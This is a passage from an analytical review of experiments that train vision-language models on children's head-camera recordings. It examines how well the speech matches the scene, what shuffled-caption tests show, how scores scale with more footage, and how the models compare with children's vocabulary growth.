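To compare the three children, Vong and Lake needed a shared test. They took concrete words from a standard checklist of early vocabulary, kept the 156 that occurred in all three children's transcripts, and used CLIP to search each child's footage for matching frames. They then checked every frame CLIP had proposed and discarded the bad ones. Forty-one categories had enough frames from every child. The pictures are cleaner than those in Labeled-S, but CLIP can't serve as an independent point of comparison on this test because it had already recognised them.

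The models trained on Sam's, Asa's and Alice's recordings scored 51%, 49% and 43% when each was tested on frames from the same child. If a model is always right on the words it has learned and picks at random on the rest, those scores correspond to about 14, 13 and 10 of the 41 words. All three scores are far above chance, so the original finding wasn't specific to Sam. Sam's score may be slightly inflated, because some of his test frames came from videos used in training.

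Alice's recordings supplied about as many training utterances as Asa's (72,810 against 71,101), so the amount of speech can't explain the six-point gap between them. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that the cause was referential alignment, or how well the speech matched what the child was seeing. Alice's parents often talked to each other about things unrelated to what she was looking at.

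Their own figures give this only weak support. To decide when to stop training, they set aside some utterances and kept those that CLIP rated as matching a frame. About 10% passed for both Alice and Asa, and 13.5% for Sam. By that rough measure, the speech around Asa matched the scene no better than the speech around Alice, yet Asa's model did nearly as well as Sam's. CLIP's ratings of a small sample may miss what a person notices in the videos. Alice's test frames may also have been harder.

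### Did the choice of algorithm matter?

Vong and Lake tried three language encoders. One averaged the words, with some added information about their order, another was a small transformer, which can interpret each word using the words before it, and the third was the same transformer with the extra task of predicting the next word. None was consistently better. Vong and colleagues had found much the same in 2024. A model whose language encoder read words in sequence scored 58.9%, one limited to a single frame per utterance scored 59.3%, and one whose vision encoder started from scratch scored 58.3%.

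Vong and Lake think these results show that the data matter more than the model, but they tested a narrow range of models. All three language encoders were paired with the same frozen vision encoder and learned from still frames with a contrastive loss. The test also presents one word at a time, so, as they acknowledge, it couldn't detect whether a model had become better at using the rest of the sentence. The results better support the narrower claim that a better language encoder doesn't help with naming pictures. The experiments barely address whether a different way of linking words to objects would help.

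### What a success can prove

A single program that learns "ball" from Sam's recordings is enough to refute the claim that the word cannot be learned from such input without inborn constraints on meaning. This result changed the mind of Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped create SAYCam. She said in Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* that she had believed learning a word's meaning took "some specific machinery built into your mind", but now accepted that "in at least one case" it did not.

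Linda Smith, a psychologist at Indiana University, called the study an elegant demonstration but told Scientific American that it was not sufficient evidence of what happens when a child learns language. Vong and colleagues write that their results do not rule out richer mechanisms in children, but show that such mechanisms "are not essential for making genuine progress". Lake himself pointed out that CVCL does very well on "sand" and "car" but no better than guessing on "hand" and "room", which is not how children's vocabularies develop.

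Eva Portelance, a computational linguist at the Mila institute in Quebec, objected that the study dealt only with nouns for physical things, while children also learn verbs, abstract words and sentence structure early on. Vong and colleagues partly concede this. They expect their model to do worse on verbs, whose meanings unfold over time, because it sees isolated frames. Vong and Lake allowed verbs among the 156 candidate words in their replication, but the final 41 categories all name things or places.

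Another limit matters more for the dispute over data and algorithms. Showing that some words are learnable doesn't measure how far the model is from a child, or how quickly more footage would narrow the gap. CVCL's score on Sam's 61 hours could come from a model that would improve rapidly with more data or from one that is already close to its limit.

The model's failure on "hand" shows how hard it is to tell from a single model what caused an error. The test is partly responsible, since CLIP fails on "hand" too. Vong and colleagues found another cause in the recordings, where people mostly said "hand" while Sam was playing with sand. The contrastive loss rewards the network for matching both words to pictures of sand, so "hand" and "sand" ended up with similar embeddings. More footage might fix this, if adults also talked about hands at mealtimes. A built-in expectation that different words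 have different meanings might also fix it, because a learner who already knew "sand" would look for something else that "hand" could refer to.

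## Experiments that change how well words match the scene

A comparison of three children can't establish whether mismatched speech limited Alice's model. Testing this requires measuring how well speech matches the scene, and changing that match while keeping the pictures and the words the same.

### How often speech matches what the child sees

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured how well words matched the scene in 325 hours of speech from the BabyView recordings of 19 children from families that speak only English. They took one frame per second of each utterance, computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each frame and the words, and kept the highest value. They counted an utterance as highly aligned if that value reached 0.24, a threshold from earlier work on SAYCam.

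By this standard, 12.64% of what adults said was highly aligned with what the child saw. The share ranged from about 8% to about 16% across families.

To check CLIP against human judgment, Tan and colleagues first tried asking people to rate pairs from one to five, but the ratings seemed likely to be noisy because "alignment" is such a vague word. They then gave 80 adults a four-choice test built from 732 pairs. Some people chose which of four frames matched an utterance, and others chose which of four utterances matched a frame. People identified a pair more often when its CLIP similarity was higher, reaching 50% correct at a similarity of 0.25, very close to the threshold. That is a fairly lenient standard, since people would score 50% if they recognised the match a third of the time and guessed otherwise.

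CLIP overrates some matches and underrates others. It gave a high similarity between "Should I get you a fork?" and a frame of a kitchen with no fork in view. It also gave low similarities to some matches that people recognised. CLIP crops each frame to its centre, which can cut out a toy at the edge.

Frank and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how strongly each utterance referred to an object visible in its frame. It marked 10% of BabyView's pairs as aligned, but a comparison with human ratings of 1,500 pairs suggested the true rate was about 16%. In 7% of all pairs, someone named the object, and most of the other aligned utterances were phrases like "look at that!"

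Longer utterances match the scene better than short ones. "Here are your blue shorts with the dinosaurs" describes the scene, unlike "Hi baby". Some of this difference may come from CLIP, which was trained on captions and may do better with sentences that resemble them.

Even when only one utterance in ten matches the scene, BabyView's rate of speech gives about 70 matched utterances an hour, or nearly 280,000 in a year of waking hours.

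### An alignment score for a whole dataset

Lin and colleagues wanted to compare child-view video with other training data, so they needed one number for a whole dataset. Their alignment score measures how well similarity alone separates true pairs from randomly re-matched ones. Let *P* be the distribution of cosine similarities among the true pairs, and *Q* the distribution after shuffling the texts among the images. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

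$$A = \mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

*A* runs from 0, when true and shuffled pairs have the same similarities, to 1, when their similarities never overlap. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between drawing a true pair and a shuffled one, then tells you only the pair's similarity. *A* is the average number of bits you learn about the result of the toss.

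Lin and colleagues computed the score for four datasets, once with CLIP and once with Perception Encoder, a newer model of the same type that also handles video. Ego4D is video from cameras worn by adults. "HowTo" is a random subset of HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos. COCO-MC starts from COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, and adds web photographs that fit the same captions.

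| Dataset | Average words per utterance or caption | Alignment score (CLIP) | Alignment score (Perception Encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BabyView** | 5 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| **Ego4D** | 4 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| **HowTo** | 13 | 0.193 | 0.418 |
| **COCO-MC** | 10 | 0.916 | 0.969 |

Lin and colleagues describe the two head-camera datasets as close to random pairing, but the scale exaggerates this because the score is not the percentage of matched pairs. If a tenth of a dataset's pairs matched perfectly, with similarities higher than any shuffled pair's, and the rest looked just like shuffled pairs, the formula would give *A* = 0.05. BabyView's 0.059 is therefore about what one would expect if 11% of its pairs matched, which fits the direct estimates well.

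CLIP's 0.012 corresponds to only 2.4% under the same assumptions. But the similarities of real matched and unmatched pairs overlap, which lowers the score, so both percentages are better read as rough minimums. Lin and colleagues also gave the two models different inputs, with single frames for CLIP and an average over eight frames from the clip for Perception Encoder.

### The models and the test

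Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of model on each dataset. The first, CLIP+, is a contrastive model that continues its earlier training tasks while it learns to match words and images. For every 100 steps of contrastive training, it takes 20 steps of filling in missing words and 10 steps of learning from images alone. The second is a generative model that follows the design of LLaVA. Its small language model, GPT-2, learns to produce the utterance that goes with each image.

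The amount of training data was similar across datasets. Each vision encoder first learned from about four million images or frames, each language model from 1.12 million words, and each combined model from 407,000 to 483,000 pairs.

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called Machine-DevBench. An earlier benchmark, DevBench, took its materials from studies of children, and 21% of the words in one of its vocabulary tasks never occur in BabyView. Machine-DevBench uses only words that occur in all four datasets, sampled across the full range of frequencies, from one occurrence to more than 512.

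A language model, Gemma 4, writes a short description for each target and for a distractor, and an image generator draws both in a realistic and a cartoon style. In a noun trial, the distractor comes from the same category as the target, such as a cat for "dog", so recognising that a picture shows an animal isn't enough to choose correctly. In an adjective trial, both pictures show the same kind of object, such as a red mug and a blue mug. The eight grammatical tasks use pairs of sentences such as "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog", and the model being tested must match each sentence to its picture.

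Other models then filter out trials with faulty pictures, which leaves about 3,700. Random guessing would score 50%. The overall score is the average of the word tasks and the sentence tasks, so nouns count for a quarter of it even though they make up nearly half the trials.

### Scores on matched and mismatched data

The head-camera models scored close to chance, and the models trained on captioned photographs did much better.

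| Training data | CLIP+, overall | LLaVA design, overall | CLIP+, nouns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BabyView** | 53.6% | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| **Ego4D** | 50.8% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| **HowTo** | 56.1% | 51.5% | 59.8% |
| **COCO-MC** | 66.5% | 61.9% | 77.5% |
| **COCO-MC, 25% of captions shuffled** | 65.9% | 57.7% | 76.8% |
| **COCO-MC, 50% shuffled** | 64.6% | 55.3% | 76.1% |
| **COCO-MC, 75% shuffled** | 61.2% | 50.9% | 71.5% |
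| **COCO-MC, 100% shuffled** | 48.8% | 49.4% | 49.4% |

CLIP-L, a large version of the web-trained CLIP, scores 78.8%, which is 25.2 points above the contrastive BabyView model. Replacing BabyView with a similar number of captioned photographs closes 12.9 points of that gap, or about half. PE-Core, a version of Perception Encoder, scores 88.6%, and the same 12.9-point gain closes 37% of its 35-point lead over the BabyView model. The comparison with CLIP-L is fairer because Lin and colleagues used Perception Encoder to filter the word trials, removing those in which the correct picture didn't get the higher similarity. This filtering partly explains PE-Core's 98.7% on the word tasks.

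Not all of the 12.9 points can be credited to better matching. Three quarters of the improvement on the sentence tasks comes from counting, which rose from 63.5% to 96.3%, and prepositions, which rose from 50.1% to 79.3%. Caption writers often say how many things there are and where they are, which parents chatting at breakfast have less reason to do. On relative clauses, the COCO-MC model scored 40.0%, lower than the BabyView model's 56.8%.

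COCO-MC also depends on web-scale data, even though it has only half a million pairs. To enlarge it, Lin and colleagues searched a billion web images with Perception Encoder and used a second vision-language model to check the results. Most of the pairs were therefore selected by models trained on far more data than COCO-MC contains.

### What shuffling the captions did

The shuffled versions of COCO-MC are much better evidence about matching, because the images and captions stay the same and only the pairing changes. Shuffling all the captions brought both kinds of model down to chance, as it had for Vong and colleagues' model of Sam. But partial shuffling hurt the contrastive model surprisingly little. Shuffling half of the captions lowered its score by less than two points, and shuffling three quarters lowered it by 5.3. Shuffling the last quarter lowered it by another 12.4.

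The mathematics of the contrastive loss suggests why. With enough data, the model's score estimates *r*, how many times likelier an image is with a given text than in general. Suppose a fraction *s* of the captions have moved to random images. The ratio the model learns becomes

$$r_s = (1-s)\,r + s$$

For an image with *r* = 20, the ratio is 5.75 when three quarters of the captions are wrong and 2.9 when nine tenths are. The right image still scores above an unrelated one, whose ratio is below 1, and the order of the candidates stays the same until *s* reaches 1, when every ratio is 1. So random mismatches don't teach the model anything false in the long run. They act like a shortage of data, because they weaken the signal and the model needs more pairs to detect it.

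Mismatch could still explain the failure on BabyView. A model with 75% of its captions wrong scored 61.2%, higher than the BabyView model's 53.6%, but between 84% and 90% of BabyView's pairs don't match. Lin and colleagues tested nothing between 75% and 100%, the range where the score drops sharply.

A straight line between those two results gives 53.8% at 90% shuffled, almost the same as BabyView's score. On nouns alone, the line gives 58.2%, but BabyView reached only 52.0%. The true curve probably runs above the line, because scores fall increasingly fast as shuffling increases. So mismatch could account for most of BabyView's shortfall, but the noun results suggest that something else contributes too. A few more training runs, at 80%, 90% and 95% shuffled, would show how much that other factor contributes.

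The instructional videos in HowTo provide stronger evidence that matching is not all that matters. Depending on which of five scoring methods Lin and colleagues used, HowTo was about as well matched as COCO-MC with 25% to 75% of its captions shuffled. If matching were all that mattered, a model trained on HowTo should score about 61%, and about 71% on nouns, even at the 75% level, but it scored 56.1% and 59.8%. On the older DevBench, it scored 47.7%, against 56.3% for COCO-MC with 75% of its captions shuffled.

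### What else could be wrong with the video

The vision encoders are one likely cause. Each encoder learned from its own dataset's images, which for COCO-MC were four million varied web photographs. Lin and colleagues had a simple classifier sort photographs into 1,000 categories using each encoder's output. It was right 71.9% of the time with COCO-MC's encoder, 56.0% with HowTo's and 52.9% with BabyView's. Shuffling COCO-MC's captions barely changed its encoder, so even the worst-matched version of COCO-MC had a better encoder than any video dataset.

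Good encoders matter a great deal even when the captions are correct. Lin and colleagues also trained a contrastive model on correctly paired COCO-MC without pretraining either encoder. It averaged 35.8% on DevBench, where guessing gives 37.5%, while the full CLIP+ averaged 63.3%. A network trained from scratch may need longer training than this recipe gave it, but well-matched pairs alone were not enough at this quantity of data.

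Visual clutter may also limit learning. A caption usually describes the main thing in a photograph, but a frame from a child's helmet camera may contain a cup, a bib, a spoon, hands and part of a dog. Frank and colleagues let their models match each utterance to the best-fitting of 16 regions in the frame. This should have helped a lot if clutter were the main obstacle, but the gains were modest and appeared only for some encoders and amounts of data. Perhaps a model has to know roughly what a spoon looks like before it can benefit from choosing the region that contains one.

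People around the BabyView children also average only five words per utterance, compared with ten in a COCO-MC caption. Each pair therefore offers fewer words to learn, and some of the five are words like "that" and "okay". But the speech in HowTo averages 13 words per utterance and models trained on it still did poorly, so short utterances can't be the general explanation.

The pictures are also less varied. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) examined eight kinds of object in infants' views at mealtimes. For each kind, the three individual objects an infant saw most often made up 78% of all appearances on average. An infant sees the same few cups again and again, whereas COCO-MC can pair one caption with several different photographs. In *BabyVLM*, Wang, Chandra and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that training on SAYCam alone misses the broader and more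 diverse input infants learn from.

It is less clear whether repetition is harmful. Some researchers think that seeing a few objects very often and many others rarely may help learning, because it combines similarity with variety. Frank and colleagues also found that drawing the same number of pairs from one or a few children instead of many made no meaningful difference. But their encoder had already learned from internet images, so the result provides little evidence about whether a child's few cups are enough for learning to see.

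Finally, the mismatches in a home follow patterns, whereas the calculation above assumes that each misplaced caption is equally likely to land on any image. In a kitchen, people talk about forks that are still in the drawer, and Sam heard "hand" mostly while playing with sand. Such pairings recur, so they don't cancel out, and more footage from the same house may strengthen them. Shuffled captions are a poor model of this kind of error, so the experiment may understate the harm that mismatched speech does in real recordings.

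Timing could also account for some of the mismatch. Parents talk about what has just happened or is about to happen, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that pairing words with single frames may understate how well the recordings match. When Frank and colleagues let their models choose among frames up to five seconds before or after an utterance, scores improved a little, mainly for the encoders trained on internet images.

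### Whether words and images help each other

Many developmental psychologists expect that hearing "cup" while looking at cups helps a child see what cups have in common. If the same were true of these models, the joint training should have improved their encoders. Lin and colleagues tested the vision encoders on recognising objects, judging depth and counting, and the language models on grammar and word meaning.

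| Training data | Vision: before | Vision: after CLIP+ | Vision: after LLaVA design | Language: before and after CLIP+ | Language: before and after LLaVA design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BabyView** | 45.1 | 44.4 | 36.7 | 72.4 → 71.4 | 58.8 → 54.6 |
| **Ego4D** | 45.1 | 45.2 | 31.6 | 75.2 → 73.0 | 57.3 → 53.9 |
| **HowTo** | 47.1 | 47.3 | 38.5 | 77.9 → 72.3 | 58.1 → 55.2 |
| **COCO-MC** | 55.4 | 55.5 | 49.0 | 76.2 → 76.4 | 65.1 → 58.1 |

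The largest improvement in the table is 0.2 points, well within the variation between training runs. Generative training made every encoder worse. The contrastive model mostly avoided getting worse because its training still included the original tasks, but the words did not improve it.

Poor matching can't be the only reason words didn't improve the vision encoders, because the captions in COCO-MC didn't improve them either, and nearly all of those captions fit their pictures. Either half a million pairs are too few for words to improve vision, or words can't improve it with these training methods.

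### How the data and the algorithm can both be at fault

Lin and colleagues can blame the data and still hope for a better algorithm. In their experiments, they change the data but keep the training method the same, to measure how much worse that method does when words and scenes don't match. Their contest tests whether a different method would be less affected by the mismatch, using a fixed set of data.

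There is already evidence that the answer depends on the method. When three quarters of the captions were shuffled, CLIP+ fell from 16.5 points above chance to 11.2, while the generative model fell from 11.9 to 0.9. Both models had the same images and captions, so the generative model failed to learn from information that was available to it.

Part of the reason is that training damaged the model's image encoder. Before joint training, classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours in the encoder's output was 62.4% accurate. Accuracy fell to 1.3% after generative training on the 75% shuffled data, while the CLIP+ encoder stayed at 62.3%. Freezing the encoder would probably have prevented much of this damage.

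These results are hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the paper's conclusion, that data quality matters "rather than architectural choice or scale alone". The architecture and its training recipe together made a ten-point difference on identical data. Both models were also small, and neither had a method for identifying which pairs were worth learning from.

That last ability could matter a great deal, because a home contains plenty of matched speech in absolute terms. At 280,000 matched utterances a year, a child would hear as many in under two years as there are pairs in COCO-MC, though the yearly figure is probably lower if parents record at talkative times. Frank and colleagues found that training on only the matched pairs did somewhat better than training on everything (88.8% against 81.6% on their four-choice test, with an encoder trained on internet images). They needed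 Gemini to find those pairs, and the contest forbids outside data. An infant can follow a parent's gaze or pointing finger, but a contest entry would have to find a substitute within the recordings.

The contest's *Leaderboard* calls the COCO-MC model the "topline" and describes it as an upper bound trained under the same recipe. The model's performance shows roughly how well this recipe can do with half a million well-matched pairs. A better recipe might get more from BabyView than this one gets from COCO-MC, but the experiments neither rule that out nor show that such a recipe exists. If the helmet camera seldom captures a spoon clearly enough to tell it from a fork, even a method that finds every matched utterance will confuse the two.

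## Experiments that add more footage

If child-view models have too little to learn from, their scores should rise with more footage, even if the method stays the same. Researchers tested this on vision before words. They trained vision encoders on increasing amounts of everyday video, measured how well each one recognised objects, and extended the trend to estimate how much video an encoder would need to match a person.

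### Extrapolating to human vision

*Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023) gives the most optimistic estimate. Orhan trained 78 encoders on up to 4,971 hours of video and projected that about 20,000 hours could be enough to match people at recognising objects in photographs.

Only 10% of that video came from SAYCam's child's-eye recordings. Ego4D, recorded by adults, supplied 74%, and feature films 13%. Orhan argued that the mixture hardly mattered, because in earlier work encoders trained on SAYCam had scored about the same as encoders trained on an equal length of Ego4D.

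The encoders were masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of an image (here, 80% of it). Orhan varied the amount of video from half an hour to the whole collection, the network size from 22 million to 633 million weights, and the image size from 224 to 476 pixels on a side. Orhan then gave each encoder some further training on labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and measured how often the right label for a new photograph was among its five best guesses. People get at least 90% on this measure.

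Orhan fitted all the scores with one formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = (\alpha_n \log n + \beta_n)(\alpha_d \log d + \beta_d)(\alpha_r \log r + \beta_r)$$

Here *n* is the amount of video, *d* is the number of weights and *r* is the number of pixels. Because the three bracketed terms are multiplied together, ten times as much video adds more points in a large network with sharp images than in a small one with coarse images. The first row below is measured, and the other two are projections.

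| Video | Weights | Image size | Accuracy, about 1% of labels | Accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5,000 hours** | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| **10,000 hours** | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| **20,000 hours** | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

Only the last projection with the more generous labelling passes 90%. But the same experiments implied that, with the smallest network and the coarsest images, reaching human accuracy by adding video alone would take between one million and 100 million years of it. In a 2021 paper, Orhan had varied only the amount of data and reached a similarly impractical figure. If the 2023 fit is right, much of the apparent shortage of data was due to small networks and low-resolution images.

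There is some reason to doubt the fit, though, because the formula doesn't cap accuracy at 100%. One more doubling of all three quantities would put accuracy in the last column at 104% or more. Orhan tried two other formulas and got broadly similar projections, but all of them extend well beyond the measured range.

Orhan also converts hours to years as if children never slept. He equates 20,000 hours with 2.3 years, but at 4,000 waking hours a year, it is five years. On harder versions of ImageNet, whose pictures look unlike the originals, the projection comes close to the human average of 72.3% only with 25 times the video, weights and pixels. Orhan puts that much video at 14.2 years and considers it broadly within human limits, but a person would need 31 years to see that much while awake.

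### The first BabyView curves

Long and colleagues repeated the experiment using only video from children's head cameras. They trained encoders with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on between 1% and 100% of a combined set of SAYCam and the first 430 hours of BabyView, then added the rest of the 868-hour BabyView release. They used the same network size throughout. To test each encoder, they froze it and trained only a simple classifier on top, using labelled photographs.

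Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours of footage, but so slowly that the trend line reaches human performance on ImageNet only after more than ten million hours, or at least 2,500 years of waking life. The encoders also lagged at judging depth and at segmentation, which means assigning each part of a picture to a category.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Depth error (lower is better) | Segmentation score |
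|---|---|---|---|
| **Curated web images** | 84.5% | 0.307 | 44.5 |
| **ImageNet** | 77.6% | 0.456 | 34.7 |
| **Ego4D** | 54.4% | 0.525 | 23.8 |
| **SAYCam** | 52.5% | 0.518 | 21.1 |
| **BabyView, 430 hours** | 52.2% | 0.526 | 22.0 |
| **SAYCam and BabyView, 430 hours** | 53.3% | 0.511 | 22.5 |
| **SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours** | 53.3% | 0.505 | 22.8 |

Adding all 868 hours of BabyView to SAYCam nearly triples the footage but raises the ImageNet score by less than one point. Ego4D is about seven times as long as SAYCam and covers more varied activities, yet the encoder trained on it scores only two points higher. BabyView's sharper picture didn't help much either.

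ImageNet has only 1.4 million training photographs, less than a tenth of the 16 million frames in the smaller combined set, but the encoder trained on it scored 24 points higher. Part of that lead comes from testing on photographs from the same collection. But the ImageNet encoder also did better on depth and segmentation, which use other pictures. So the number of images can't be the main reason for the gap between these encoders. ImageNet's photographs are much better training material for this method, probably because they are varied and tend to show one thing clearly.

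Long and colleagues' figure of ten million hours and Orhan's 20,000 answer different questions. As Long and colleagues point out, they used a different algorithm and did not use the labelled photographs to adjust the encoder. They also counted only the model's first guess, whereas Orhan allowed five, and they kept the network the same size.

Text from the same recordings scaled much better than the images. Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 on transcripts and tested whether it preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered ungrammatical ones. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The model scored 63.5% after 1.7 million words of BabyView speech and 65.1% after 3.4 million words from BabyView and SAYCam together. With 24.5 million words from CHILDES, an archive of hand-transcribed conversations with children, it reached 78.3%. Long and colleagues suspect that transcripts resemble the text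 language models usually learn from, whereas head-camera frames look nothing like curated photographs.

### Word learning on 2,441 hours

Frank and colleagues separated learning to see from learning words. They paired six frozen vision encoders with the same simple word learner. Each combination received between 3,000 and 1,686,105 frame-utterance pairs from 2,441 hours of English recordings of 48 children. Three of the encoders were off-the-shelf DINOv3 models, with 22 million, 86 million and 304 million weights. The other three were the same sizes but had learned only from BabyView frames.

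They trained several models on each amount of data, 270 in total for the main experiment, each with a different random start and a different sample of pairs. They then gave every model the four-choice test on 60 of the Konkle objects, with 100 trials per word. A word too rare to be in a model's vocabulary counted as a guess. They used another 117 categories of Konkle photographs to choose the point in training at which to test each model.

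The model scored 81.6% with the largest off-the-shelf encoder and all the pairs. A learner that knew 45 of the 60 words and guessed the rest would score about the same. The model trained on 61 hours of Sam's recordings had scored 34.7% on a similar set of photographs.

The child-view encoders did far worse at every amount of data, though with enough pairs they were clearly above chance. Frank and colleagues plot these scores without listing them, and say they match earlier work. On the same 60 objects, Vong and Lake's models had scored 36% to 37% when trained on Sam's recordings, 30% on Alice's and 28% on Asa's, which corresponds to knowing about nine, four and two words respectively. Those models learned from between 71,000 and 123,000 utterances, so their scores show how well child-view training works with about that much data, but not with 1.69 million pairs.

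The S-shaped curve that Frank and colleagues fitted is easier to interpret when written in terms of the number of pairs *N* itself:

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = 25 + \frac{U-25}{1+(N_0/N)^{\gamma}}$$

Here *U* is again the ceiling, *N*<sub>0</sub> is the halfway point counted in pairs, and γ, which equals 0.434/*s*, sets how steep the climb is. Rearranging it gives

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-25}{U-\text{accuracy}} = \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\gamma}$$

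The left side is the improvement a model has made divided by the improvement still possible. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies that ratio by 10<sup>γ</sup>. Performance therefore grows rapidly near the bottom of the curve and barely grows near the ceiling, where the model has already made most of the possible improvement.

The off-the-shelf models got far enough up the curve for the fit to give some idea of their ceiling. The child-view models stayed low on the curve, where a fit can't estimate the ceiling and the halfway point separately. We therefore can't tell whether child-view encoders would eventually support a toddler's vocabulary or level off well short of it.

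### The tenth of the pairs that carries most of the information

More pairs helped, but some helped far more than others. Frank and colleagues trained their best model on only the 172,000 pairs that Gemini had rated as aligned, a tenth of the data. It scored 88.8%, or about 51 words' worth, which was higher than when it was trained on all the pairs. Filtering also helped the child-view encoders, but they still scored much lower.

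The effective data multiplier for aligned pairs was more than 9.8, since training on 172,000 of them gave better results than training on 1,686,105 pairs from the whole mixture. Most of this advantage could arise simply because the model learned nothing from the other nine tenths of the corpus, which would make each aligned pair worth about ten average pairs. The extra seven points suggest that the unaligned pairs also did a little harm.

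To confirm this, Frank and colleagues did the reverse, removing the aligned pairs and leaving about 1.51 million. Accuracy fell sharply. As a control, they instead removed the same number of unaligned pairs, matched to the aligned ones for utterance length and noun frequency, and accuracy rose slightly. Removing aligned pairs also removes many nouns, so the control removed words like "ball" about as often, but without removing the occasions when a ball was in view.

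Gemini's ratings were not perfect. If people would call 16% of the corpus aligned, as the comparison with human raters suggests, about 120,000 aligned pairs were still among the 1.51 million. The model still did badly, perhaps because the aligned pairs Gemini missed were the ones where the object was hard to see, such as a spoon half hidden behind a bowl.

Vong and Lake had already suspected from SAYCam that the number of well-matched pairs determines how well a model learns, more than the average quality of all pairs does. Judged by CLIP similarity, Sam's recordings contained 9,320 well-matched pairs, Asa's 3,514 and Alice's 3,223. Sam's model did best on the Konkle objects, which fits this idea, but Alice's model did slightly better than Asa's with fewer well-matched pairs. The removal experiment on BabyView is much stronger evidence.

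For the smaller training sets of aligned data, Frank and colleagues took the highest-rated pairs first, so the first 10,000 pairs are better matched than the last 10,000. This drop in quality probably makes the curve for aligned data flatter than it would be if the added pairs were as good as the best ones.

The unaligned pairs were still useful for learning how words are related. Frank and colleagues compared the model's embeddings of nouns with adults' judgments of how closely the words are related. The correlation was 0.31 for the model trained on the full corpus. It was lower for the model trained on aligned pairs, though still higher than one would expect from so few pairs. When a parent talks about lunch and spoons in front of a bookcase, the model can't learn what a spoon looks like, but it may still learn that spoons go with lunch. Word2vec, a method that learns only from which words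 occur near each other, reached 0.45 on the same utterances.

### More footage or more children

The 2,441-hour corpus is longer than SAYCam and more varied, since it comes from 48 children instead of three. To find out which difference mattered, Frank and colleagues fixed the number of pairs at 30,000, 100,000 or 300,000 and changed how many children supplied them. Whether the pairs came from one child or a few made no meaningful difference, so the gains from a larger corpus came from its size.

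No single child's recordings could supply the largest of the three amounts of data, because the most-recorded child contributed only 192 hours, or about 134,000 utterances at the average rate. The comparison also used only the largest off-the-shelf encoder, so the result may not hold for an encoder that has to learn what objects look like from the recordings.

Who is speaking also seems to matter little. The training data include speech from the child wearing the camera, which is apparently as useful to the model as a parent's. When Frank and colleagues removed the utterances that software had attributed to that child, leaving 1.30 million pairs, the score fell by as much as when they removed the same number at random.

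### Converting pairs into years of childhood

To compare the models with children, Frank and colleagues converted training data into time. They assumed 697 utterances an hour, the average in their recordings, and 4,000 waking hours a year:

$$\text{years} = \frac{N}{697 \times 4000} \approx \frac{N}{2.79\ \text{million}}$$

The full corpus of 1.69 million pairs is then about 0.6 years of experience. Three years would supply about 8.4 million pairs, five times as many.

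The speech rate is the weak point of the conversion. The median child in the corpus heard 702 utterances an hour, with a confidence interval from 637 to 747. Varying the rate within that interval changes the estimated size of the corpus only between 0.56 and 0.66 years. But if parents do record mainly at talkative times, the average over a whole day is lower. At 350 utterances an hour, the same pairs would represent 1.2 years.

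The formula for the curve gives a rough estimate of what five times the data might achieve. Suppose that the spread *s* is 0.5, an illustrative value rather than a fitted one, so that γ is 0.87. Five times the pairs would then multiply the ratio of ground gained to ground remaining by about four. Starting from 81.6%, the model would reach 84% if its ceiling is 85%, and 94% if its ceiling is 100%. Filtering the existing pairs raised its accuracy to 88.8% without any new footage.

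To compare the models with children, Frank and colleagues used Wordbank, a database of parents' reports. They drew on 2,807 reports on American children aged 8 to 18 months and 5,721 on children aged 16 to 30 months. Forty of the 60 test words appear on the checklist for the younger group, and the researchers scored both children and models on those 40. The omitted words, such as "trumpet" and "rug", are also harder for the models. The researchers converted the share of children who knew each word into a four-choice score, counting unknown words as guesses.

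The models begin to learn from only a few thousand pairs and improve gradually. One-year-old children know few of the words, although they have already had more hours of experience than the corpus contains. During their second year they overtake the models, improving much faster than any model does. Giving a model more speech does not by itself produce such an acceleration.

Parents' reports may exaggerate how late the children start. Parents can miss the first signs that an infant understands a word, and the parents of the older group report only which words their child says. A child who looks at the right picture on hearing "banana" but can't yet say the word would count as not knowing it. A laboratory test of the same children would probably show an earlier and more gradual rise.

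The models' time axis is also misleading because it counts only the pairs used for learning words and leaves out the images the vision encoder had already trained on. An off-the-shelf encoder's 1.7 billion images, shown at one per second for 4,000 hours a year, would last about 118 years. Even the child-view encoders had trained on every frame in the 2,701-hour release before word learning began, including in the runs with only 3,000 pairs. These runs therefore measure how quickly a learner with a finished visual system picks up names, whereas an infant has to develop vision and learn names at the same time. Frank and colleagues describe the curves as showing the effect of more data, not development, since the models also go over shuffled pairs up to 20 times.

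They also tried a harder vocabulary test from LEVANTE, a set of tasks for children aged 5 to 12. The best model scored 48%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the children's scores again rose much more steeply. Frank and colleagues attribute part of the low score to test words missing from the recordings, but only 17 of the 159 words never occur in the transcripts. If the model guessed on those, it scored about 51% on the other 142. Some of the 142 are presumably too rare to learn, and the models drop any word that occurs five times or fewer. Even the youngest children in this comparison have been awake for some 20,000 hours, about eight times as many as the corpus contains, so one would expect a low score from the shortage of data alone.

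### Why the child-view encoders fall behind

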